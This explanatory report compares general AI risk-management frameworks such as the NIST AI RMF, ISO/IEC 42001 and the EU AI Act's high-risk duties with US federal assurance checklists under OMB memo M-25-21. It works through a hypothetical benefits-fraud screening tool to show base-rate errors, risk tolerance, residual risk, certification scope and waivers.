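# General AI risk-management frameworks compared with public-sector assurance checklists, and the safeguards the frameworks leave out

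## What frameworks, checklists and safeguards are

An AI risk-management framework is a document that tells organisations how to find, judge and reduce the harm their AI systems might do. The best-known example, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that writes technical guidance, is meant to suit organisations as different as a bank, a hospital and a two-person start-up. An assurance checklist is narrower. It lists specific duties, and an inspector can mark each one met or not met for one system, usually before anyone may switch that system on. Companies that sell AI often say they follow a framework, while public bodies that decide who gets a benefit, or whom the police investigate, often have to satisfy a checklist.

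A framework might advise an organisation to consider the people its system affects, while a checklist might require the head of the programme to sign an impact assessment (a written analysis, done before the system is used, of whom it may affect and how) and file it with the ministry by a set date. It is easy to check whether the signed assessment exists, but much harder to say what would count as failing to "consider" people. NIST deliberately chose the looser form. Its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) describes the core of the planned framework as "not a checklist of actions to perform" and proposes a catalogue of outcomes that organisations could adopt voluntarily.

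### A hypothetical benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 2% are fraudulent. The agency buys a tool that reads each claim and flags the suspicious ones for investigation. The tool flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. The same arithmetic applies to any tool that looks for something rare.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
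| Fraudulent claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| All claims | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

The tool catches 1,600 of the 2,000 frauds but also flags 4,900 honest claims, so only about one flag in four is right (1,600 out of 6,500, or 24.6%). Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on honest claims produces more flags than a high success rate on fraudulent ones.

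A salesperson could truthfully describe the same tool more favorably. It classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, though a tool that never flagged any claim would classify 98% correctly. If the company had tested it on a sample in which half the claims were fraudulent, 94% of its flags would have been right. The flags are right less often at the agency only because a much smaller share of its claims are fraudulent.

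### The basic terms

The company that built the screening tool is its developer, and the agency that runs it on real claims is the deployer. In *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its framework, NIST notes that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and that deployers may not realise their own use carries risks the developer did not see. A developer may also measure risk differently from its customers, or withhold its method. An agency that bought the tool because of the 94% figure would learn about these problems from its claimants.

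A safeguard is a measure that prevents, limits, reveals or repairs harm from an AI system, such as a rule that a caseworker must read the whole file before any payment stops. Risk managers usually call this a control. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines a control in its standard ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". ISO adds that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume. For example, a short-staffed office that receives 6,500 flags a year, or 125 a week, could end up approving them unread despite the caseworker rule.

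NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is willing to accept in pursuit of its goals. The hypothetical tool, which wrongly flags 4,900 claims a year, would be acceptable to an agency that tolerates 5,000 but not to one that tolerates only 1,000. Both agencies could truthfully say they follow the NIST framework, because NIST states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST tells organisations to follow the law and the rules of their sector where those set a tolerance, and otherwise to define a reasonable one themselves.

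Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If caseworkers caught nine in every ten wrong flags, 490 honest claimants a year would still be investigated, though claimants had no part in setting the risk tolerance. NIST notes that residual risk directly affects users and others subject to a system, and it wants the provider to document this risk so that users know about it.

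Assurance means gathering and judging evidence that a system, and the process behind it, meet stated requirements. For example, an outside reviewer might pull 200 flagged files and check whether a caseworker opened each one before the payment stopped. The word comes from accounting, and people do not use it consistently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from audit. In the paper's account, an audit looks at a system's results, mostly after launch, and tends to be punitive, while assurance also covers how people designed, built and introduced the system, runs throughout its life, and aims at improvement. The paper acknowledges that other researchers use "audit" for much the same work, so a buyer offered either one should ask what the reviewer will examine.

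### Four kinds of document

Frameworks and checklists differ in how specific they are and in what happens to an organisation that ignores them. These two differences are easy to confuse.

Organisations face no penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance or adopting only part of it. In the *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST describes its framework as "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific" and expects organisations to apply it "in varying degrees and capacities". A document's label does not reliably show whether it is voluntary guidance. ISO 31000, for example, is an international standard, but ISO classes it as guidelines and says that organisations cannot use it for certification.

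With a certifiable management-system standard, an outside body can inspect an organisation and issue a certificate. A management system is the set of policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs some part of its work, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard for managing AI. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that assessors judge the management system, so individuals cannot use the standard to certify their own competence. For the same reason, the certificate does not show that an organisation's products are accurate. A developer that runs its policies and reviews as the standard requires could hold a valid certificate and still sell the benefits agency a tool whose flags are wrong three times in four.

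Binding law applies to an organisation whether or not it has agreed to it. In the United States, the Advancing American AI Act, as summarised in AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*, requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI and adopt risk-management practices. It is easy to check whether an agency has made a list, but the requirement to adopt risk-management practices, at least in the summary, is about as vague as a voluntary framework, even though it is compulsory.

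Unlike a general legal duty, a condition of use is set by a government or a sector body, such as a health regulator or a police authority, which forbids anyone under its control to use a system until certain things are in place. A finance ministry might forbid the benefits agency to switch on its screening tool until an official has signed the impact assessment. The sanction for not meeting the condition is that the tool stays off. Checklists usually take this form, and many allow a waiver, which is an authorised official's recorded decision to excuse one system from one requirement. The condition may rest on a statute. For instance, the AI in Government Act of 2020 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to issue guidance on how federal agencies use AI.

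A document can also move from one kind to another. If the benefits agency writes parts of the NIST framework into its purchase contract, those parts bind the supplier, although NIST never made them compulsory. NIST also publishes crosswalks, tables that match the provisions of one document to those of another, to help organisations that use several documents. In its one-page summary of the framework (2025), it invites outsiders to contribute more. A match in a crosswalk means that two provisions deal with the same subject, but not necessarily that they require the same amount of work or that both have any force.

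### Where the AI documents came from

Most of this began outside AI, in general risk management and computer security. ISO published the first edition of ISO 31000 in 2009 as a common method for managing any kind of risk in any organisation, and the current text is only 16 pages long. The user sets the scope and criteria, identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria and then treats them, while consulting, monitoring and keeping records throughout. NIST adopted much of this method. Its concept paper cites individual clauses of ISO 31000, borrowing the wording for risk identification and referring to the clause on risk analysis. NIST also modelled the structure of its AI framework on its own Cybersecurity Framework. Similarly, ISO/IEC 42001 follows the pattern of the older security standard ISO/IEC 27001, which combines rules for a management system with a list of controls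 that staff can go through one at a time.

AI risk-management frameworks inherit ISO 31000's focus on the organisation, which can leave out harm to other people. The standard deals with "risk faced by organizations", and ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This works well for a firm worried about a warehouse fire, because the firm that accepts the risk also suffers the loss. A benefits agency's objectives, however, may be to cut fraud and pay on time. If a wrong flag makes a claimant lose a month's rent money, that loss counts as a risk only if the agency has made fair treatment one of its objectives. For AI, NIST also counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment, but it leaves the organisation to decide how much harm is acceptable.

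### "Super intelligence" in US documents

President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order covers new documents outside statute and leaves existing laws, regulations and contracts unchanged.

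The scope has not changed either. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives SI the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's, but under the order the benefits agency's modest screening tool would count as SI.

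Usage remains mixed. In November NIST (2026) announced a draft "NIST SI Report" on attacks against machine-learning systems. Yet NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated the day after the order, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying AI.

### What "we follow the NIST framework" establishes

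A procurement officer at the benefits agency asks the supplier how it manages risk, and the supplier replies, "We follow the NIST framework." The officer learns from this that the company knows the vocabulary and claims to have a process for finding and handling risks. If the claim is true, there should be records of that process, and the officer can ask to see them.

Little else follows from the sentence. NIST does not certify anyone, so the claim is the supplier's own. Kim and colleagues place the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 among the tools that organisations mainly use to govern their own systems, and they argue that external review gives stronger grounds for trust. The supplier may have applied all of the framework or only a few pages of it. It will have chosen any risk tolerance with its own customers and costs in mind, and it may never have seen the agency's claims, caseworkers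 or backlog. NIST itself writes in *Framing Risk* that effective risk management needs accountability, clear roles and the right incentives, and that "use of the AI RMF alone will not lead to these changes".

So the officer should ask for evidence about this tool in this use. That includes which parts of the framework the company applied and which version, since NIST is revising the 2023 text. The officer should also ask how the tool performed on claims like the agency's own, with fraud at about 2%, and how many honest people it flagged. A single accuracy percentage is not enough, for the reasons shown in the arithmetic. Finally, the officer should ask for the supplier's written list of residual risks, the uses it advises against, and the name of anyone outside the company who has checked any of this.

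Only the agency, not its supplier, can decide whether 4,900 wrongly flagged claims a year is tolerable, who reads the files before payments stop, and what happens to a claimant whose payment is stopped by mistake. A developer could follow all of the NIST framework without settling any of these questions.

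## What the general frameworks ask for

The benefits agency might deal with a supplier that follows the NIST framework, one with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or one preparing for the European Union's AI Act. All three should have written down how they manage risk, but they differ in who decides how much harm is too much and in what proof they could give the agency.

### The NIST framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023. More than 240 companies, universities, civil-society groups and public bodies contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The Core, the working part of the framework, divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers the whole organisation, while Map, Measure and Manage usually cover one system at a time. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and the categories into 72 subcategories, each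 describing an outcome.

| Function | Subject | Categories | Subcategories | An example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles, training and culture | 6 | 19 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (2.3) |
| Map | What a system is for and whom it could affect | 5 | 18 | The organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance (1.5) |
| Measure | Testing and monitoring | 4 | 22 | Testers demonstrate performance in conditions like those of real use (2.3) |
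| Manage | What the organisation does about the risks it found | 4 | 13 | Staff have a way to deactivate a system that misbehaves (2.4) |

About half of the 72 subcategories call for a document of some kind, which a buyer can request. None of them sets a number, a deadline or a required form for the evidence. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a fixed order. Users may apply every subcategory or only those that suit their resources and capabilities.

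This freedom makes gaps hard to see. An organisation can skip Measure 3.3, which covers ways for people to report problems and appeal against outcomes, without having to record or explain the omission.

### One risk followed through the four functions

One risk is that the benefits agency stops an honest claimant's payment because the tool wrongly flagged the claim. The agency decides to apply the whole framework, including any parts its supplier left out.

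NIST expects most users to begin with Govern. The agency makes a senior executive responsible for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3) and sets out which tasks belong to the tool and which to caseworkers (Govern 3.2). Because it is buying the tool, it also needs a policy on suppliers (Govern 6.1) and a fallback in case the system fails (Govern 6.2), such as going back to checking a random sample of claims by hand.

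Under Map, staff write down what the tool is for and whom it could hurt (Map 1.1). They might specify that it selects files for a caseworker to read and never stops a payment itself. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is (Map 5.1), drawing on similar systems, public incident reports and people outside the team. In this example, an honest claim has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the claimant could then lose a month's rent. The agency also has to write down its risk tolerance (Map 1.5), which it sets at no more than 1,000 honest claimants investigated a year. NIST says the agency should then know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision.

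The salesperson's 94% figure would fail Measure 2.3, which calls for evidence from conditions similar to those in which the system will run. The supplier obtained that figure from a sample in which half the claims were fraudulent, so the agency tests the tool on its own past claims, where fraud runs at about 2%. To judge whether 4,900 wrong flags a year is an improvement, the agency also needs to know how often caseworkers wrongly investigated people before the tool arrived. NIST points out that a system meant to augment or replace human work calls for some human baseline.

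The agency then checks for bias (Measure 2.11). Suppose one honest claimant in ten fills in the form with an interpreter's help, and the tool flags 20% of those claims but only 3.3% of the other honest ones. That makes 1,960 wrong flags in the small group and 2,940 in the large one. The total is still 4,900 and the overall error rate is still 5%, despite a sixfold gap between the groups. The agency would achieve the outcome described in Measure 2.11 simply by evaluating fairness and documenting this gap. Any duty to narrow it would have to come from elsewhere, such as discrimination law.

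Measure 1.3 is similarly loose about who assesses the system. It allows internal experts who did not build it, independent outsiders, or both. The organisation consults affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so one that tolerates more risk can justify consulting fewer people.

In Manage, the agency uses the results to make decisions. If caseworkers catch nine in ten wrong flags, the agency investigates 490 honest claimants a year, well within its limit of 1,000. If monitoring shows that tired caseworkers catch only seven in ten, the number rises to 1,470 and the agency has to respond (Manage 1.3). NIST's four options are to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk. The agency could hire more caseworkers, make the tool flag fewer claims, stop using it, or accept the risk by raising its limit to 1,500.

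Nothing in the 72 subcategories rules out that last option. NIST expects tolerances to change over time, and *Manage*, part of its companion guidance, suggests that organisations review and recalibrate them in light of monitoring. It also suggests documenting decisions about tolerance, so an agency that followed the advice would at least leave a record of the change. A reviewer should look for that record and check whether the limit changed before or after the bad results came in.

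NIST says an organisation should safely stop developing and using a system until the risk is under control if the system is already causing severe harm, is about to cause significant harm or could lead to catastrophe. But the organisation itself judges whether any of these conditions is met. NIST also concedes that a risk-management framework may not be readily applicable where people cannot yet settle what level of risk is tolerable.

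At the end of this exercise, the agency's only proof of compliance is a folder containing its risk-tolerance decision, harm estimate, test results and list of residual risks. Manage 1.4 calls for documenting residual risks to buyers and end users, and the end user of this tool is the caseworker. Claimants are covered mainly by Manage 4.3, which calls for telling affected communities about incidents and errors after they happen.

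### The Playbook and the profiles

The guidance on recalibrating tolerances comes from the Playbook, an online companion in which NIST explains each subcategory and adds suggested actions, questions to document and further reading. For example, the Playbook suggests that organisations set up a procedure for telling buyers about residual risks and the requirements for safe operation. It also suggests recording who will maintain, re-verify and update the system after launch.

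These suggestions are closer to something an inspector could check, but NIST does not want people to use them that way. Its *Playbook FAQ* describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor an ordered list of steps" and the suggestions as "specific but not too granular". Elsewhere NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" as apply to them. But anyone may reuse the material, so the benefits agency could attach twenty of the documentation questions to its tender and require written answers.

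NIST also writes profiles, which apply the framework to one technology or sector. It released the Generative AI Profile in July 2024 for systems that produce text, images or other content. The Profile describes 12 risks that these systems create or worsen, including "confabulation", NIST's term for confidently stated falsehoods. It also links more than 200 suggested actions to individual subcategories. If the benefits tool used a language model to summarise each claim, the model might invent a second job for the claimant. The Profile would help the agency plan tests for such errors.

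The Profile's coverage is deliberately uneven. Its working group concentrated on governance, content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from), pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. The suggested actions mainly address those four subjects, according to the text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, and NIST left further subcategories and risks for later editions. A supplier can therefore work through the whole Profile without covering the whole framework.

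The next profile, for critical infrastructure, is at a much earlier stage. Sheh and Stanley (2026) propose it in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a short concept note that NIST released on 7 April 2026. The sectors include energy, water and transport, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (ANSI, 2026). The profile would point operators to particular practices and help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. The examples include robots with fail-safe controllers, plant-monitoring systems hardened against hostile input, and optimisation software that degrades gracefully and alerts a human supervisor when conditions turn bad.

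Operators of power stations already work to strict engineering limits, so this profile could be stricter than the main framework. Sheh and Stanley intend to address the sector's need for rigorous testing and for deterministic behaviour, where the same input always produces the same output. But the note contains no requirements yet and is largely a plan and a request for information about existing uses, points of confusion and gaps in guidance. NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a mailing list and a discussion channel on its *Concept Note* page. Its topic page, last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the document as a concept note.

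### Where the revision of the NIST framework stands

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended NIST revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The wording appears in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. NIST treats the recommendation as a task the plan assigned to it.

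NIST has not announced a finished revision of its framework. NIST (2026) listed the revised framework under "Looking Ahead" in slides dated 27 March 2026. In June, NIST described version 1.0 as "being revised" on the framework's main page and showed no later version. In August, the online text still carried a notice that a revision was in progress. On its programme page, updated on 30 September, NIST invites comments on a separate proposal for evaluating AI systems but announces no new edition of the framework.

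Some vendors' websites describe a version 2.0, but NIST's own pages show no such document. If a bidder claims to comply with it, the agency should ask for a copy and a link to the NIST page it came from.

NIST has also not named the subcategories it will change. The category most exposed to change is Govern 3, whose heading begins with workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. Govern 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk, and Map 1.2 has similar wording on the demographic diversity of the people who establish a system's context. The closest the Core comes to climate change is Measure 2.12, which covers the environmental impact of training and running AI models. None of the 72 subcategories contains the word "misinformation", so that part of the instruction must concern other passages or the profiles.

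Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define people's roles in overseeing AI systems, which in the benefits agency means the caseworkers who read flagged files. It has little to do with workforce diversity but sits under the same heading, so if NIST deleted the whole category instead of rewording it, Govern 3.2 would disappear too unless NIST moved it elsewhere. It is less clear whether Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, would be affected, because the plan refers to diversity, equity and inclusion and does not mention testing for bias. An agency that depends on any of these provisions can protect itself by citing "version 1.0, January 2023" in its contracts and copying out the text it needs.

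NIST says it will update the Playbook after it revises the framework, so the two may differ for a time.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. An organisation that wants a certificate cannot pick and choose among its main clauses as it can among NIST's subcategories. Clauses 4 to 10 are all compulsory. An organisation must:

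- decide which activities its management system covers, in light of its circumstances (clause 4);
- commit its leaders, adopt an AI policy and assign roles (clause 5);
- plan how it will assess and treat risks, and set objectives (clause 6);
- provide competent people, resources and controlled records (clause 7);
- carry out the assessments and treatments it planned (clause 8);
- monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews (clause 9);
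- correct failures and keep improving (clause 10).

Clause 6 contains most of what matters to a claimant. The organisation sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, assesses its risks against them and draws up a treatment plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the residual risks. The standard also requires a separate impact assessment of the consequences for individuals, groups and societies, and the organisation must consider the results when it assesses risk. This partly makes up for the AI standards' narrow focus on the organisation's own objectives, which they inherited from ISO 31000. Managers must now consider harms such as a claimant's lost rent, though they still decide how much harm is acceptable.

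Annex A adds 38 controls in nine groups, and the standard's Annex B gives guidance on each control under a matching heading. The crosswalk that NIST hosts between its framework and the standard's final draft also lists 38 Annex B headings.

| Group of controls | Number | An example of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review of the AI policy |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles and responsibilities |
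| Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools and staff |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Effects on individuals and groups |
| System life cycle | 9 | Verification and validation |
| Data | 5 | Quality and provenance |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Communication of incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Allocation of responsibilities |

An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It checks its chosen controls against this list to make sure it has not overlooked one it needs. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A council that only buys finished tools might reasonably exclude some controls on designing AI systems. A developer that excluded the control on communicating incidents would need a much better reason, and its auditor could challenge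 a justification that conflicted with the developer's own risk assessment.

The most useful difference between ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework is the statement of applicability, in which an organisation seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must give its reasons for leaving out a control. A user of the NIST framework can leave out a subcategory without explaining why. But the statement protects outsiders only if they can read it, and the certificate on a supplier's website usually does not include it. The benefits agency should therefore require the statement as a condition of the tender.

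The organisation hires a certification body, ideally one that a national accreditation body has approved, because ISO does not issue certificates. Auditors first review the documents, then visit or interview staff to check whether the system operates as described. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors.

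A valid certificate is therefore good evidence that an outside auditor has examined the supplier's management system, found that it works and will return to check it again. It covers only the activities in its scope statement. A certificate for "customer-service software developed at the Dublin office" would be no use to an agency buying a fraud tool from the same company's Madrid office. Even when the scope is right, auditors check only a sample of records, which may not include any for the tool being bought. They also judge the supplier's process against the supplier's own risk criteria. If the supplier accepts a 5% error rate on honest claims and its managers have properly approved that decision, the standard sets no limit that the auditor could use to overrule them.

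ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, is easy to confuse with ISO/IEC 42001 because both deal with AI risk. It gives guidance on risk management, following the structure of ISO 31000 and adding AI-specific material, such as typical sources of risk and the stages of a system's life at which to look for them. An organisation might use it to work out how to do the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Organisations cannot be certified against ISO/IEC 23894, so a supplier that advertises such certification has either misunderstood the standard or is trying to mislead buyers.

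### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is mandatory for the organisations it covers. It bans a few uses of AI, but most of its detailed duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they form part of a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device or a lift. Others are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for benefits, or whether to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits.

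The duties would very probably apply to the benefits tool. The Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work, so the supplier might argue that the tool only prepares files for a human decision. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and scoring individual claimants for signs of fraud looks very much like profiling.

Article 9 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to run a risk-management system throughout the product's life. The developer must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. It must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate. It must also supply information and, where appropriate, training. The developer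 has to test against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand, which makes it harder to change the thresholds after seeing the results.

The Act comes closest to setting a risk tolerance where it requires that residual risk be "judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who decides or set a numerical limit. In practice the developer judges first, and a regulator or court may later disagree. This differs from the NIST framework because the risks that count include those to claimants' fundamental rights, and a developer cannot defend itself by citing its own appetite for risk. Still, a reader could not tell from Article 9 whether 490 wrongful investigations a year would be lawful.

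Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. If the agency has too few caseworkers and they approve 125 flags a week without reading them, the developer may still have done everything that Article 9 requires.

The next six articles are more concrete.

| Article | What the developer must do | What this means for the benefits tool |
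|---|---|---|
| 10: data | Train and test on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, taking account of the setting | A test sample in which half the claims are fraudulent would be hard to defend |
| 11: documentation | Write technical documentation before selling the system, and keep it up to date | A regulator can ask to see how the developer tested the tool |
| 12: logs | Build the system so that it records events automatically | An investigator can trace which flag came before a stopped payment |
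| 13: information for deployers | Supply instructions that cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, results for particular groups | The agency should learn about the sixfold gap from the instructions |
| 14: human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it, and can guard against over-reliance | A caseworker can dismiss a flag without a workaround |
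| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each and declare the accuracy figures | The developer must give figures, but the Act sets no minimum percentage |

An inspector could mark several of these duties met or not met, such as whether the documentation exists and whether the system keeps logs. Other provisions require the developer to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, and the logs under its control for at least six months. Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" are more open to interpretation. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in the detail. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard, a developer that complies with it is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself give a developer that presumption.

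Article 72 requires the developer to have a plan for post-market monitoring and to actively collect and analyse data, including data from deployers, on how the system performs throughout its life. If the benefits agency's caseworkers overturned three out of four flags, the developer should find out and use that result in its risk management under Article 9. The Act has separate rules on reporting serious incidents, and on complaints and explanations for the people affected.

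The law requires only limited outside checking. For most uses in Annex III, including benefits, the developer assesses its own system, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Independent bodies assess some biometric systems and many products that already needed outside approval. National authorities can demand documents afterwards, and a company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

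None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and the product duties to 2 August 2028. A supplier that calls its benefits tool "AI Act compliant" today is describing its preparations for duties that no authority can enforce yet. The agency can ask for the draft technical documentation, and it can write Articles 9 to 15 into the contract if it wants their protection before December 2027.

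### The documents side by side

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. They cover values such as fairness, transparency and accountability, and include advice to governments. The principles are not legally binding and contain no procedure that an inspector could check, but they have influenced the other documents, and NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from them.

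The table leaves the principles out and compares the documents that an organisation could plausibly claim to follow.

| Document | Legal force | Unit assessed | Who sets the threshold | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework 1.0 | Voluntary, unless a contract or law adopts it | The organisation under Govern; mostly single systems under Map, Measure and Manage | The organisation, within any limits from law or its sector | None from NIST; the organisation may hire a reviewer |
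| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, unless a contract or law adopts it | The organisation's management system, within a stated scope | The organisation's managers, through their risk criteria | A certification body, if the organisation wants a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary guidance | The organisation's way of managing risk | The organisation | None; certification is not available |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The individual system | The developer at first; regulators and courts can disagree | Self-assessment for most Annex III uses; independent bodies for some biometric systems and many products; inspection by authorities |

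## Government-wide checklists in the United States and Canada

If the benefits agency belonged to the US or Canadian federal government, an official would have to work through a list of duties for the tool. Each government has one such list for nearly all its departments, so the agency could not settle every question based on its own risk tolerance.

### When a US agency must treat AI as high-impact

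OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually known as M-25-21, sets out the US duties. OMB issued it on 3 April 2025 to replace the March 2024 memo M-24-10. It covers executive-branch agencies, including independent regulators, but not national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its risk practices. Other agencies had 365 days to document that they carry out seven minimum practices for every "high-impact" use of AI.

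AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. That includes effects on someone's privacy, job, housing or access to critical government services. Even a short statistical formula counts as AI if it was fitted to past claims, but a program that only applies rules written by people does not.

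OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. One covers decisions about benefits and the detection of fraudulent use of government services, so the agency would have to start by presuming that its screening tool is high-impact.

The agency can rebut the presumption by having an official explain in writing to its Chief AI Officer, the senior official who promotes and oversees its use of AI, why the tool does not meet the definition. OMB sees the explanation only if it asks. Under M-24-10, the Chief AI Officer had to decide this personally, based on a documented risk assessment, and report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

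Disputes tend to be about the meaning of "principal basis". According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, read the phrase narrowly in August 2026 and told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work supplies a separate justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the agency would not have to apply the minimum practices even though an AI recommendation will obviously influence the hiring decision.

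The benefits agency could make the same argument as OPM, since a caseworker is supposed to read each file before a payment stops. But the argument is weaker here because OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and the tool alone picks which 6,500 of the 100,000 claims the caseworkers look at. If they approve the flags without reading the files, there is no independent review. The agency would find this out through monitoring, but M-25-21 would no longer require it once the agency had classified the tool as not high-impact.

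### The seven minimum practices

If the tool is high-impact, the official works through the practices below.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What this could mean for the benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing before deployment | Plan tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, identify the expected benefits and prepare to mitigate risks | Run the tool on past claims, where fraud is about 2% |
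| 2. Impact assessment | Document purpose, data, effects, costs and review, and have an official sign to accept the risk | A named official signs for 4,900 wrong flags a year |
| 3. Monitoring | Test and review the system periodically, where feasible, and mitigate the problems found | Notice when caseworkers start missing more wrong flags |
| 4. Training | Give operators periodic training specific to the system | Teach caseworkers that about three flags in four are wrong |
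| 5. Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | Require a caseworker to read the file before a payment stops |
| 6. Remedies or appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Extend the existing benefits appeal to cover flagged claims |
| 7. Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they report | Collect comments from claimants and caseworkers |

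An agency must test a tool it has bought even if the vendor keeps the code secret. It can, for example, query the tool and observe its answers, or send the vendor test data and get the results back. OMB's companion memo on purchasing requires contracts for high-impact uses to ensure compliance with the minimum practices, so vendors should expect such requests.

The impact assessment is the most detailed practice. The agency has to compare the tool with its existing process, summarise the data behind it, describe its potential effects on privacy and civil rights, and schedule reassessments. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the tool then looks for gaps. The reviewer's comments go to the official who will accept the risk, so that official cannot later claim to have been unaware of them. OMB wants agencies to let trained officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level",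 which for this tool might mean a programme manager.

### Stopping, pilots and waivers

If a high-impact system does not comply with the practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". In that case, the benefits agency would have to turn off the flags and switch to its manual fallback.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. The agency still applies the practices where practicable, and people should be able to opt in and out when possible. OMB does not define "limited", so a trial on 20,000 claims might qualify even though it would wrongly flag 980 honest claimants.

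The Chief AI Officer can also waive one or more of the practices for a specific application. To do so, the officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency also publishes a summary of the decision and the reasons for it, as far as law and policy allow.

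These conditions make a waiver harder to obtain than a finding that the tool was never high-impact. A weakness is that the Chief AI Officer, who grants waivers, is also responsible for expanding the agency's use of AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the memo describes Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

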